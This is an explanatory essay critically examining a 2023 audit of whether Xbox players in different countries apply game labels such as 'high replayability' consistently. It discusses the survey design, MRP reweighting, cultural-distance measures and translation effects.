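# Rock Yuren Pang's 2023 audit of whether annotators in different countries apply labels in the same way

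## Why annotators' countries matter, and the 2022 survey of Xbox players

Pang, Cenatempo and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Cross-Cultural Consistency of Human-Annotated Labels for Recommendation Systems*, asked whether people in different countries mean the same thing when they apply a label such as "cozy" or "high replayability" to a video game. They surveyed 5,174 Xbox players in 16 countries and analysed 280 combinations of game and label. Players broadly agreed across countries on most combinations but split by country on 55, for which the team suggests both cultural and linguistic reasons. On the measure the researchers chose, a statistical model trained on answers from many countries also predicted the disputed labels better than one trained only on American answers.

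### How a label reaches a recommendation

A label here is a description of an item, such as a genre, a mood or a claim about difficulty. Recommendation systems, the software that predicts which items a user will want and ranks them, often take labels as input. An annotator is a person who decides whether a label applies to an item. Companies commonly find annotators through crowdsourcing, which means splitting a large job into tiny tasks and offering them to online workers at low pay.

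Pang and colleagues divide the process of turning labels into recommendations into four stages. In the first, a platform, its users or an outside board may choose the labels. A label can be too broad to help buyers, as "Action-Adventure" is because it covers so many games. Labels can also overlap, and annotators given "Action", "Adventure" and "First-Person Action" may tick all three. Whoever writes the list must also choose between a yes-or-no question and a scale, and people read scales differently.

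The next step is annotation, in which the platform recruits people and asks them which labels fit which games. Engineers then train a model on the answers to predict missing labels. The last step is the decision, in which the recommendation system uses the predictions to rank games, so a game with a high predicted score for "action" rises in an action fan's list.

Pang and colleagues studied only annotation and did not test a working recommendation system. Their annotators were players, not people hired to label games. They concede that a badly chosen label will produce disagreement however carefully a company recruits annotators, so they have to assume that their own labels were sound. That assumption looks questionable in places, since their list contains both "is an action game" and a label for games that are great for "fast-paced action, surprises, thrills, and adrenaline", which is close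 to the kind of overlap they warn about.

### Disagreement as noise, and the case against

Before 2022, the usual practice was to treat disagreement between annotators as noise. A company gives each item to several people and keeps the majority answer. This improves accuracy when the annotators' mistakes are independent. For example, if each of five annotators has an 80% chance of being right, the majority is right about 94% of the time. On this view, disagreement reflects careless workers or vague instructions.

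*Shop The Look* (2020), an account of how Pinterest built a visual shopping system, is a typical case. The engineers wrote guidelines for rating fashion and home decor, then scored each labelling platform on how often its workers agreed with one another and with a set of expert answers. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a popular marketplace for such tasks, was quick and cheap but did poorly on both measures, and the disagreement left the team with few high-quality labels.

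This attitude is often sensible. In *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, researchers working with annotators in India found that speech recognition systems seemed to perform differently for urban and rural speakers, but the gap disappeared once they cleaned the labels. A transcript can be wrong because what a speaker said is a matter of fact, but it is much less clear that anyone is wrong about whether a game is cozy.

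Majority voting has another weakness when annotators' labels differ by group. Suppose eight in ten annotators come from a country where most people call a certain game highly replayable, and the other two come from a country where most people do not. The vote gives the larger group's view. Recruiting ten thousand more annotators in the same proportions would give the same result and make it look more certain.

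Newer research on this problem claimed that annotators' identities shape how they understand a task, so part of their disagreement is information about who is answering. Pang and colleagues mention two attempts to build on this idea. In 2019, Barbosa and Chen designed a way to assign tasks that considers workers' demographics and pay. In 2022, Gordon and colleagues built a system that models each annotator separately and can give more weight to minority groups' answers, much as a court might compose a jury. Davani et al. (2024) later complained that work in this area often showed that groups of raters differ without examining why. Pang and colleagues did examine the reasons, which is much of what makes their paper interesting.

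### What was known about the annotators

The best evidence for their concern is that, as they write, over 91% of annotators on Mechanical Turk come from the United States or India. The figure comes from *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, for which Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018) posted a five-cent survey on the platform every 15 minutes from March 2015 to July 2017. They collected answers from 39,461 workers, 75% of them in the United States and 16% in India.

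The American share varied with the time of day, from about 45% at 10:00 UTC to about 90% at midnight. Indian workers were more willing than others to take the survey, so the raw 16% overstates their share. *Demographics of Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, 2010) reported an earlier survey in which about 50% of workers were in the United States and 40% in India. The two countries dominated both surveys, but the balance had moved a long way towards the Americans by the later one. The later data were nearly six years old when Pang and colleagues presented their paper. They offer no comparable count for the wider labelling industry, only press reports that companies increasingly send the work to particular developing countries where annotators cost less.

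Their account of Netflix is less precise. They say Netflix introduced a global algorithm in 2015 and gave its smaller markets recommendations learned mainly from viewers in the United States and other developed Western countries. But that December, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), who worked at Netflix, wrote in *The Netflix Recommender System* that the company still ran separate copies of its algorithms for each region. Netflix was developing a single system that would share data across countries, to improve recommendations in small countries without affecting those in large ones.

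Netflix's *A Global Approach to Recommendations* announced the finished system after the company launched in 130 more countries in January 2016. The post gave the example of a community of anime fans, fewer than 10% of whom lived in Japan. Netflix argued that pooling data from all countries serves such a community better than using data from any one country. Morris (2016) reported the company's position more bluntly in *Netflix says Geography, Age, and Gender Are ‘Garbage’ for Predicting Taste*.

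This does not refute Pang and colleagues, because Netflix was learning people's tastes from what they watched, and people who share a taste can still label things differently. A Korean and an American can love the same game, for example, and disagree about whether it is highly replayable. But this difference between taste and labelling also makes Netflix a weak example of the problem with annotators.

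*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) presents a Google dataset of about 58,000 English comments from Reddit, each labeled with one or more of 27 emotions or with none. The 82 raters were all native English speakers from India. Three of them judged each comment, and two more joined when the first three had no label in common. The team gave at least some thought to the mismatch between Indian raters and a largely American site, since a footnote cites research in which Indian and American English speakers judged emotion along largely the same dimensions.

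Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, later announced that 30% of the dataset was "severely mislabeled". It had drawn 1,000 comments at random and asked its workers whether the original emotion was reasonably accurate, and it counted strong errors in 308. Edwin Chen of Surge AI gave the same account in an interview with the Center for Data Innovation. Pang and colleagues repeat the 30% figure and attribute the errors to a cultural divide over American English. Surge AI has an obvious interest in the finding, and its post about Google's mistakes also advertises its own workforce.

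Some of the errors involve sarcasm or American idiom. The raters had labelled a comment celebrating cold McDonald's food as "love", and "hell yeah my brother" as "annoyance". Other errors are harder to attribute to culture. One comment called two children repulsive and was labelled "approval", which Surge AI could explain only as poor work. The company also blamed Google for hiding which Reddit forum each comment came from. It did not report having Americans label the comments under Google's conditions, or Indians label them with more context, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 308 errors came from nationality, missing context or carelessness. The episode makes a cultural effect plausible but does not show how large it is. It is also very unlikely to have prompted the Xbox survey, which had closed by the time The Next Web (2022) covered Surge AI's finding on 14 July.

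### The survey

The study began inside Microsoft. Pang, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, interned at Microsoft Research in 2022 under Allison Koenecke. Pang's adviser at the university was Katharina Reinecke, whose research includes how people relate to technology across languages and cultures, according to the Allen School's *We come in PEACE*. Jack Cenatempo of Microsoft Research co-led the paper, and most of the other co-authors came from the company's Xbox division. Koenecke, by then at Cornell University, was the senior author. The Xbox connection gave the team access to players around the world and determined the kind of label they could study.

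In May and June 2022, Pang's team emailed an unpaid survey to Xbox players in 16 countries: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Germany, Greece, India, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea and the United States. The team chose these countries to cover every region of the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places countries by their populations' answers to questions about values.

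Players in India, Nigeria, Singapore, South Africa and the United States received the survey in English. Players elsewhere received it in one of eight other languages, except for a small group of bilingual volunteers who also answered in English. Native speakers translated the text and then translated it back, a standard check in which differences from the original should reveal changes in meaning.

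Respondents first selected the games they had played in the past year from a list of 11 popular games, which the paper does not name. They then judged the selected games against 28 labels, which the team originally wrote in English. Four of the labels come from graded questions about the complexity of the controls, the time needed to learn the game, the skill required and replayability. For example, a player could rate a game's replayability as low if one play-through gave most of the experience, or high if the game could be played "an infinite number of times".

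The other 24 were tick-boxes covering descriptions such as "pacifist", "zen" and "violent", the feelings a game produces, its art style, and where the fun comes from. The questionnaire does not define "zen" or "cozy", which suits an audit of how people understand the words. But an empty box does not show whether the player thought the label did not fit or did not consider it. If players in one country tick boxes more readily, some of that difference will look like a different understanding of the labels.

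Of the 19,822 people who answered at least part of the survey, 5,174 (about a quarter) finished it and gave full demographic information. The questions about age and gender were optional and came near the end, so a player could judge every game and still be left out of this group. The typical respondent was an American man between 25 and 44. Pang and colleagues attribute this to who signs up for Xbox emails and who fills in a long survey without pay.

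A table in their appendix has 14,661 entries, one for each game that each respondent labelled. Americans supplied 8,378 of them (57%), and Mexico came next with 1,072. The selection below gives each country's total and the smallest and largest number of respondents it had for any one of the ten games in the main analyses.

| Country | Entries, all 11 games | Fewest for one game | Most for one game |
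|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8,378 | 203 | 1,413 |
| Mexico | 1,072 | 36 | 194 |
| Nigeria | 348 | 3 | 84 |
| Japan | 345 | 13 | 62 |
| India | 200 | 1 | 51 |
| Singapore | 110 | 4 | 18 |
| Saudi Arabia | 70 | 1 | 15 |

Pang and colleagues reweight the answers to correct for this imbalance, but reweighting adds no new opinions, so three Nigerians' answers about a game remain weak evidence about Nigerian players. They also state that, to protect privacy, they ran no analysis on subgroups of five or fewer. This seems hard to reconcile with country estimates for every game they kept, because Nigeria had three respondents for one game and four for another, and Singapore had four for a third.

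Pang and coauthors dropped one of the eleven games because only 394 people had labelled it, which left ten games and 280 combinations of game and label. They also dropped India and Saudi Arabia, because several games had almost no respondents there, and non-binary players, all of whom lived in the United States. They could not examine differences between racial groups within a country because the survey, for legal and privacy reasons, did not ask about race.

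That leaves 14 countries, which cover less of the cultural map than the team had planned. Losing India is especially awkward because it matters to the paper's own argument. The second-largest group of Mechanical Turk workers lived there, and all 82 GoEmotions raters came from there. India supplied more entries than Singapore, which stayed in, but they were concentrated in a few games. The main analyses therefore can't show whether Indian and American players apply labels differently, and Indian answers are used only in a side test of how well the models predict.

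## How the study found labels that countries disagree on

The sample had so many American men and so few players from some countries that raw averages would have been a poor guide to what Xbox players think. Pang and colleagues corrected for this with multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP), which models answers by demographic group and then reweights the groups to match a known population. Giordano, Cima and colleagues call MRP a "workhorse" for surveys that do not draw a random sample in *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026).

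### From answers to country estimates

The first step is a logistic regression, a model that predicts the probability of a yes-or-no answer. For a given game and label, it adds up four numbers:

log-odds of "yes" = baseline + gender effect + age effect + country effect

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no", and they convert directly into a probability. The regression is Bayesian, so it starts from a mild assumption about the likely size of the effects and updates it with the survey answers. It gives an estimate for every kind of player, such as Korean women aged 25 to 34. The model has no extra term for being both Korean and a woman, so the estimated gap between men and women is the same in every country on the log-odds scale.

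The second step is the reweighting, or post-stratification. Microsoft knows how many Xbox players of each age group and gender live in each country, and the team used these figures to average the estimates:

group estimate = (N₁ × p₁ + N₂ × p₂ + …) / (N₁ + N₂ + …)

Here each N is the number of Xbox players in one group, and each p is the model's estimate for that group. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women would call a game cozy. A sample that is 90% men gives a figure of 58%. But if only 60% of the game's audience are men, the formula gives the correct figure of 52%.

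The most persuasive example of the method also comes from Xbox. For *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues polled 345,858 Xbox users before the 2012 American presidential election. Men made up 93% of their sample but only 47% of voters, and the raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost. After adjustment with MRP, the estimate on the day before the election was within 0.6 percentage points of the result.

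That success may not carry over to Pang's study. Wang and colleagues adjusted for eight traits, including party and vote in the previous election, which are strong predictors of how someone will vote. Pang's team had only age, gender and country, and it is much less obvious that age and gender predict whether someone finds a game zen. But Pang's team wanted to describe Xbox players, which is easier to do with a survey of Xbox players than describing a whole electorate.

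MRP also assumes, as Giordano and colleagues state, that people with the same recorded traits answer alike in the survey and in the population. For example, 30-year-old Korean women who finish a long, unpaid survey from Microsoft must answer as those who delete the email would have. If the people who finish are more enthusiastic players, and such players find games more replayable, reweighting by age and gender won't remove the error. The survey asked how often people played, but according to *Introduction to MRP*, the method can in principle use a personal trait only if it appears in both the survey and the population figures. The population figures that the team describes cover age, gender and country.

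### Why small countries borrow from the others

The "multilevel" part of MRP handles countries with few respondents through partial pooling. The model treats the country effects as draws from a common distribution and pulls each country's estimate towards the average. The pull is stronger when a country has fewer answers, and a country with no answers gets the average of the others.

A tutorial for Stan, the software the team used for its models, shows the effect of partial pooling on the hit rates of 18 baseball players after 45 attempts each. Pooling moved the best rate from 0.400 to 0.283 and the worst from 0.156 to 0.250, close to the overall average of 0.265. For 14 of the 18 players, the pooled estimate was closer than the early rate to how they hit over the rest of the season. The exceptions include the best and worst starters, who went on to hit 0.346 and 0.200. Pooling improved the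 estimates overall, but it also shrank real differences between players.

Nigeria, for example, had four respondents for one of the games. For a rough calculation, suppose that the average across countries is 50% and that a typical country's true figure is 7.5 points away from it. An average of four answers has a standard error of about 25 points, so the weight on Nigeria's own answers is 7.5² / (7.5² + 25²), or about 8%, and the rest comes from the other countries. If all four Nigerians say yes, the estimate rises only to about 54%. The weight on a country's own answers would be about 57% with 60 respondents and about 96% with 1,000.

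This is a sensible way to handle labels from four people, since it keeps chance differences from looking like a national disagreement. But it also means the study could easily miss a real disagreement in Nigeria or Singapore.

The calculation is simpler than the real model. Giordano and colleagues describe MRP with logistic regression as essentially a black box, because nobody could tell how much each group of respondents contributed to an estimate. Their paper, which appeared three years after the Xbox study, offers an approximate way to do so. The contributions can be strange. In their example of estimating support for same-sex marriage in California, slightly more support among respondents in some Midwestern states would have lowered the Californian figure.

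In *Exploring the Performance of Multilevel Modeling and Poststratification with Eurobarometer Data*, Toshkov tested how well MRP recovers differences between countries. He repeatedly drew subsets from a survey with representative samples in every European Union country, and compared the MRP estimates with the full results. The average correlation over ten questions was 0.90, but MRP was weaker at ranking the countries correctly and at getting individual countries' values within a plausible range. Most of the adjustment came from modelling the country averages, not from the reweighting. If the same holds for the Xbox data, partial pooling shaped the country estimates more than Microsoft's population figures did. Toshkov also found that samples drawn in proportion to countries' populations did no worse than samples with equal numbers from each country, which is mildly reassuring for a survey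 with so many Americans.

### The test for disagreement

With an estimate for each of the 14 remaining countries, Pang and colleagues applied a two-part test to every game-label pair, meaning one label judged for one game. They call a pair "inconsistently conceptualized" if it meets both conditions:

- The standard deviation of the country estimates is above 0.05, or five percentage points.
- At least one country's estimate is above 50% and at least one is below.

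The second condition reflects majority voting, because a pair that meets it would receive the label in one country but not in another. Of the 280 pairs, 55 (about one in five) met both conditions. The team calls the other 225 "consistently conceptualized".

In a hypothetical case where half the countries are at 44% and half at 56%, the standard deviation is about six points and the pair is inconsistent. If half are at 60% and half at 95%, the countries are much further apart, but the pair counts as consistent because every country's vote comes out as yes. This makes sense if a company will turn the answers into a yes or a no, but less sense for a recommendation system that ranks games by a predicted score, where the gap between 60% and 95% could matter a great deal.

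The test's two conditions also don't account for uncertainty in the country estimates. A Bayesian model gives a range of plausible values for each country, and that range must be far wider for Singapore than for the United States. Yet a country at 49% counts as a "no" even if there is too little data to reliably tell it apart from one at 51%.

The share of disputed game-label pairs, 55 out of 280, depends on which labels the team asked about, so it is not a general rate of disagreement over labels. The team asked about all 28 labels for every game, including labels that plainly do not fit. Few players in any country will say that a game set on Earth is located in space, so pairs like that are bound to be consistent. A list with fewer obvious mismatches would probably have produced a higher share of disputed pairs.

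### One action game and two labels

The paper's running example is a popular action game and the label "high replayability". The model estimates that under 39% of Korean players would apply the label, compared with 59% of American players. A majority vote in each country would therefore give the game the label in the United States but not in Korea.

| Would call the game highly replayable | Would not |
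|---|---|
| Brazil, Colombia, Germany, Greece, Mexico, Nigeria, Poland, United States | Argentina, Chile, Japan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea |

Countries surveyed in the same language disagreed. Among those surveyed in Spanish, Colombians and Mexicans would vote yes, while Argentines and Chileans would vote no. Of the four countries surveyed in English, two would vote yes and two would vote no. Few players answered in Singapore, so its place in the table is weak evidence.

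For the same game, annotators in every country, of both genders and in every age group reject the label "zen". The team notes that "zen" would be more open to dispute for a cozy game, which is why they classify pairs of games and labels rather than labels alone.

"High replayability" is an awkward example, however, because it was the top step of a three-step scale, not a tick-box. That step was described as playing "an infinite number of times", so anyone who picked "medium", for a game that takes several play-throughs, counts as rejecting the label, along with anyone who picked "low".

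The gap between Korea and the United States could have at least two explanations. Koreans may find the game less replayable, or they may be more reluctant to choose the top of a scale, especially one that mentions infinity. Comparing how often each country's players chose "high" across all ten games would help to separate the two. If Koreans avoided "high" for every game, the gap would reflect how they use the scale and would be weak evidence of a disagreement about replayability.

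### How much depends on the cutoffs

Pang and colleagues concede that their definition is a source of bias, because someone has to choose which groups to compare and where to set the cutoffs. There is no statistical reason to choose five percentage points over another cutoff. Grouping annotators by country also hides any disagreement within a country, for example between regions. They say that no single mathematical definition would suit every field, and they offer several checks on the one they chose.

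The researchers first loosened the definition until 132 pairs, nearly half of the total, counted as inconsistent. The results of later analyses kept the same direction but became smaller, as expected if the looser definition added milder cases. This suggests that the findings do not depend on the exact cutoff.

The team also ranked the 28 labels for each game from most to least applied in each country, then compared the rankings for each pair of countries using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The lowest value was 0.7 and the most common was 0.97, so countries largely agree on which labels suit a game best. The ranks of the inconsistent labels differed slightly more between countries, by a median of 1.5 places, compared with 1.0 for the consistent ones.

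Comparing ranks makes differences harder to attribute to players in one country ticking more boxes for everything, because that habit raises all their percentages but can leave the order of the labels unchanged. But half a place out of 28 is a small difference. The check is not independent either, because the team ranked the same estimates it had used to pick out the 55 pairs, and labels whose estimates vary more will change places more often. Partial pooling also pulls small countries' estimates toward the average, which raises the correlations.

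The team also found that estimates tend to vary more by country than by gender or age. In the replayability example, the countries span about 20 percentage points and the genders about 10. This is partly because there are 14 countries and only two genders, and the range tends to be larger across more groups. The team also compared standard deviations for all the games, and that comparison is less affected by the number of groups. Partial pooling shrinks the estimated differences between countries but not those between genders, so the true differences between countries may be larger than estimated.

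The adjusted estimates for the example game are close to the raw survey shares. This shows that correcting for age and gender changed little, and that the model did not create the gap between Koreans and Americans. The team also takes it as a sign that its respondents reflect the real population of players, which goes too far because people who answer surveys may be unusual in other ways.

### A comparison with 17 million Steam reviews

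A much larger study from September 2026 also suggests that players in different places agree about most games. In *Deciphering the Babel of Play*, Yang and Xiao (2026) collected a year of reviews in 30 languages for the 2,000 best-selling games on Steam, the largest shop for PC games. They write that players' evaluations of most of the games showed little or no systematic difference between languages. They used this initial observation to help decide where to look, and they give no count to support it.

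They then chose 28 games and used a language model to sort the opinions in 442,162 reviews. *Hollow Knight: Silksong* had a rating of 41% among reviewers writing in Simplified Chinese, many of whom complained about the translation, and an average of 93% across nine other languages. By contrast, reviewers in all ten of the largest language groups praised *RimWorld* and *Balatro*, partly for their replayability. Because the researchers chose most of the 28 games for their unusual rating patterns, the sample shows what disagreement and agreement can look like but not how common either is.

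The Steam study measures ratings and opinions, not labels. A Steam rating is the share of reviewers who recommend a game, and two players can agree that a game is violent and highly replayable while only one recommends it. So the study can't confirm that four in five game-label pairs are consistent, even though both studies found broad agreement with sharp disagreement in some areas.

When Yang and Xiao compared the same 266 games across the ten largest languages, reviewers writing in Korean and Simplified Chinese gave the lowest ratings on average, which strengthens the worry about scales. They also cite a 2013 comparison by José Zagal and Noriko Tomuro in which American reviewers emphasized replay value more than Japanese reviewers did. The first pattern could contribute to the gap over "high replayability" through general strictness, and the second through a real difference in what players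 look for.

The Steam data also group people by language, which Yang and Xiao acknowledge can hide differences between countries. In the Xbox example, averaging Spanish-speaking Latin Americans together would have hidden that Argentina and Chile differed from Colombia and Mexico.

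## Whether culture or translation explains the disagreement

Pang and colleagues offer two explanations for the 55 inconsistent game-label pairs. Players in different countries may bring different values to a game, or the translated labels may not mean quite what the English ones do. The team tested these explanations separately and found weak evidence for culture. The evidence for translation comes from very small groups of players.

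### Measuring the distance between two cultures

To measure culture, the team used the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who surveyed IBM employees around the world between 1967 and 1973. Hofstede's model, which later research extended, gives each country a score on six dimensions:

- Power distance: how far people accept that power is unequal.
- Individualism: how loose the ties are between people outside the immediate family.
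- Masculinity: how much a society prizes competition over modesty and care.
- Uncertainty avoidance: how threatened people feel by ambiguous or unknown situations.
- Long-term orientation: how much a society values thrift and perseverance for the sake of future rewards, as opposed to tradition, saving face and meeting social obligations.
- Indulgence: how freely people can satisfy their desire for enjoyment.

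Pang and colleagues kept only uncertainty avoidance and long-term orientation, which were the strongest predictors of players' answers. They argue that both are relevant to video games, where ambiguity, surprise, patience and rewards are often important. Their Cultural Distance Index (CDI) is the straight-line distance between two countries on a chart of the two scores:

CDI = √[(difference in uncertainty avoidance)² + (difference in long-term orientation)²]

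In Hofstede's published figures, South Korea scores 85 on uncertainty avoidance and 100 on long-term orientation, while Nigeria scores 55 and 13. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the gaps are 0.30 and 0.87, so the distance between the two countries is √(0.30² + 0.87²) = 0.92. Argentina (86 and 20) and Mexico (82 and 24) are only 0.06 apart. Long-term orientation accounts for almost 90% of the squared distance between South Korea and Nigeria, so the team's example of near-opposite cultures mostly reflects one dimension.

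The team then checked whether culturally close countries label games alike. For every two of the 14 countries (91 combinations), they computed the Pearson correlation between the two countries' estimates, separately for the 55 inconsistent game-label pairs and the 225 consistent ones. This correlation is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

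The correlation between countries fell as cultural distance grew for the inconsistent pairs (slope -0.3, Spearman correlation -0.4), but barely fell for the consistent pairs. On the inconsistent pairs, the correlation was 0.8 between Argentina and Mexico and 0.0 between South Korea and Nigeria. On the consistent pairs, these correlations were 1.0 and 0.9.

The correlation drops by 0.8 between these two examples, which is more than the general trend predicts. With a slope of -0.3, it would drop by about 0.26 between distances of 0.06 and 0.92. Nigeria's estimates are also based on very few answers for some games.

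### Problems with the cultural explanation

Pang and colleagues chose the inconsistent pairs because the country estimates varied and fell on both sides of 50%, so lower correlations among those pairs were almost inevitable. They nevertheless treat the low correlations as confirmation of their definition.

A rough calculation shows why. If countries share a common pattern and each departs from it at random, the expected correlation between two countries is:

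(spread of the common pattern)² / [(spread of the common pattern)² + (spread of the departures)²]

Among consistent pairs, the common pattern varies widely because some labels obviously fit a game and others don't. If the common pattern has a spread of 25 percentage points and departures from it have a spread of four, the correlation is about 0.98. Inconsistent pairs cluster around 50%, so the common pattern varies less. If both spreads are seven points, the correlation is only 0.5.

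When the differences between labels are much larger than the differences between countries, even a real cultural effect would hardly change the correlation. This helps explain why cultural distance seems to matter only for inconsistent pairs, but not why the correlation falls with distance among those pairs, so that part of the finding deserves more attention.

Each country appears in 13 of the 91 country pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence, and one unusual country can affect the whole trend. A simple check would be to shuffle the cultural scores among the countries many times and count how often chance alone produces a correlation as strong as -0.4, but the team does not report doing this.

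The team's method for choosing the two dimensions is also questionable. They ran a logistic regression that predicted whether a player would apply a label from the player's age and gender, the game, the label and the six scores of the player's country. It had 407,512 observations, or 28 labels for each of 14,554 entries. But everyone in a country has the same six scores, so the regression can compare at most 16 countries when it estimates the effects of those scores. Another 10,000 answers from Mexico would make the estimates for Mexico more precise but would add very little evidence about uncertainty avoidance in general.

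The coefficients were -0.289 for uncertainty avoidance and -0.241 for long-term orientation, so players in countries with high scores applied fewer labels overall. If the regression used scores from 0 to 1, as the CDI does, the two coefficients together would mean that a label applied by 50% of Nigerians would be applied by about 43% of Koreans. The same shift in log-odds applies to "violent", "zen" and every other label, because the regression has no terms that let culture affect some labels more than others. It therefore identifies cultural dimensions associated with applying fewer labels, but doesn't show that players understood the labels differently.

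### Habits of answering

Survey researchers call such a habit a response style, a tendency to answer in a certain way whatever the question. The best known is acquiescence, the tendency to agree. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of attitudes to family and gender in Europe, explains that ignoring acquiescence makes it hard to separate cultural differences in attitudes from differences in how people answer. It cites a comparison in which Greeks acquiesced more than Germans. Both countries took part in the Xbox survey.

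Findings differ on whether acquiescence rises or falls with uncertainty avoidance. Van Dijk, Datema and colleagues (2009), in *Acquiescence and Extremity in Cross-National Surveys*, found more acquiescence in countries with high uncertainty avoidance. Anne-Wil Harzing's 26-country study, described in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017), found the same. But a survey of about 18,000 employees in 19 countries found less acquiescence in such countries, which matches the direction of the Xbox result. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities*, a 2014 review, describes the evidence on uncertainty avoidance as less consistent than that on collectivism. Fischer, Fontaine and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that acquiescence plays only a small role.

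Most of this research used agreement scales, and ticking a box labeled "cozy" is a slightly different task. The research still makes it reasonable to suspect that response style produced the Xbox coefficients, though it is not proof. The team could have investigated this possibility.

An earlier paper had found, in data from 45 countries, a curved relationship between how developed a country is and how strongly its people report experiences of love. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024) reanalysed the data in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, allowing for the fact that people in some countries choose the ends of a nine-point scale more readily. The curve became weaker, and they could no longer distinguish it from zero.

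However, a general reluctance to tick boxes cannot easily explain why correlations fall with cultural distance. If Koreans tick fewer boxes for everything, their 55 estimates all drop by roughly the same amount, and their Pearson correlation with another country's estimates hardly changes. Choosing the dimensions and testing them on the same answers is therefore less circular than it appears, because the regression measures overall ticking, which has little effect on the correlation.

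Response style could still lower the correlation if it affected some questions more than others. Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras found in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons* (2006) that national differences in response style change with question format. The Xbox survey used both tick-boxes and graded questions. Players who tick boxes freely but avoid the top of a scale would give their country an unusual pattern of labels even if they understood every label as Americans do.

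### How much a country's score can tell

*Dimension data matrix*, a page on Hofstede's own website, advises researchers to treat the scores with caution because different studies rarely find the same dimensions. According to the page, Hofstede liked to say that "dimensions do not exist" and are products of the imagination that help people understand cultures. Another page, *The 6D model of national culture*, compares its maps of the scores to rough "climate maps" because people within a country can vary quite a bit.

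Small choices about the data can also change the CDI. Greece's original score for uncertainty avoidance is 112, which the website reduces to 100 for researchers who want a scale with a maximum of 100. The difference of 0.12 is twice the whole distance between Argentina and Mexico.

*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) compares two sets of cultural scores for Saudi Arabia, which Pang's team dropped for lack of respondents. Hofstede gives the country 80 for uncertainty avoidance and 36 for long-term orientation, while a 2021 study by Almutairi and colleagues gives it 64 and 27. The United States scores 46 and 26, so its distance from Saudi Arabia is 0.35 on Hofstede's figures but only 0.18 on the later ones. Part of the gap between the two sets may come from how the scores are calculated. In the 2013 version of Hofstede's questionnaire, each score combines a country's average answers to four questions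 with a constant that the researcher chooses, which makes scores from separate studies hard to compare.

The index also does poorly on the study's running example. Brazil scores 76 and 44 in The Culture Factor's *Country Comparison tool*, which puts it 0.35 from the United States, yet a majority in both countries would call the action game highly replayable. Argentina and Mexico are almost identical on the index, but a majority would call the game highly replayable in only one of them. One label for one game can't refute a trend across 55 pairs of countries, but it shows how little the index helps explain a particular disagreement.

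Pang and colleagues accept much of this. They write that culture may play a "non-negligible role", but that they cannot draw firm causal conclusions about it. They concede that Hofstede's model may oversimplify, that a country is an imperfect stand-in for a culture, and that cultures change over time. They sensibly advise companies to consult experts on the cultures concerned rather than rely on an index. Their result is best read as a reason to look for cultural causes, since it does not establish one.

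### Comparing English with the local language

Translation is easier to test than culture because the team could compare people in the same country who had read the labels in different languages. In Brazil, Germany, Mexico and Poland, some players had answered in English and others in the local language. The team kept only those who often played games in English, then matched people who had answered in different languages but were alike in age, gender and gaming experience.

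Matching requires a way to decide how alike two people are. The team used the Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √[(x − y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − y)]

x and y are lists of two players' traits, and S is a table of how much each trait varies and how strongly the traits are correlated. The formula scales each difference by how much that trait varies, so a ten-year age gap counts for less in a group with a wide range of ages. It also avoids counting the same difference twice. If older players usually have more gaming experience, for example, a gap in experience adds little once the formula has accounted for the gap in age. The team used a cutoff to rule out poor matches.

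The audit's main example is whether a certain action game "makes me feel amused or laugh". This is a different game from the one in the replayability example, which had too few matched players.

| Country | Matched players | Yes in English | Yes in local language | Difference in points (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 34 | 37% | 58% | -21 (-54 to +12) | 0.33 |
| Germany | 26 | 81% | 44% | +38 (+4 to +71) | 0.02 |
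| Mexico | 16 | 44% | 22% | +22 (-26 to +71) | 0.68 |
| Poland | 16 | 25% | 88% | -63 (-100 to -18) | 0.02 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if language had no effect. The German and Polish differences are significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, but the intervals are so wide that the true effects could be modest or very large. If the 16 matched Poles were split evenly between the languages, two of eight said yes in English and seven of eight in Polish. A standard exact test on those numbers gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is weaker evidence than the reported 0.02.

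English raised the share of players who said yes in Germany and lowered it in Poland. Pang and colleagues point out that the effect need not go in the same direction everywhere, because each translation can differ from the English in its own way. This is true, but it makes the explanation hard to disprove, since almost any pattern of differences would fit it.

A more serious problem for the translation explanation is that language effects were significant for nearly the same share of labels that countries applied inconsistently (36%) as of those they applied consistently (34%). If each game-label pair counts once, one pair among the 55 makes up nearly two percentage points, which is the entire gap. Translation may well change how people answer, but these figures give almost no reason to think it explains why countries disagree on some labels and not others.

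Both percentages are also surprisingly high, since with a cutoff of 0.05, chance alone should make about 5% of effects significant. Perhaps language matters for a third of all labels, or perhaps the statistical method produces too many false positives with so few people. The team's results for the first action game support the second possibility. They had fewer than four matched players per language, yet they report that English lowered the share choosing "zen" by 17 points relative to Portuguese, significant at the 1% level. In groups that small, a 17-point gap could be the difference between one player in two and one player in three.

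### Who answered in English

The caption to the team's chart describes bilingual players as "randomly surveyed" in English or their local language. According to the methods, however, the English survey went to Xbox Ambassadors, who are known to be bilingual and have signed up for extra messages from Xbox, while other players in those countries received the survey in the local language. The two groups therefore differ in their enthusiasm for Xbox as well as in the language of the survey.

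Matching on age, gender and gaming experience can't remove this difference. Ambassadors might find Xbox games funnier or have more patience for long surveys. Pang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Ambassadors could be a fundamentally different population. English did not raise the share in every country, as it should have if Ambassadors were more positive about everything. But Polish and German Ambassadors may differ from their compatriots in different ways.

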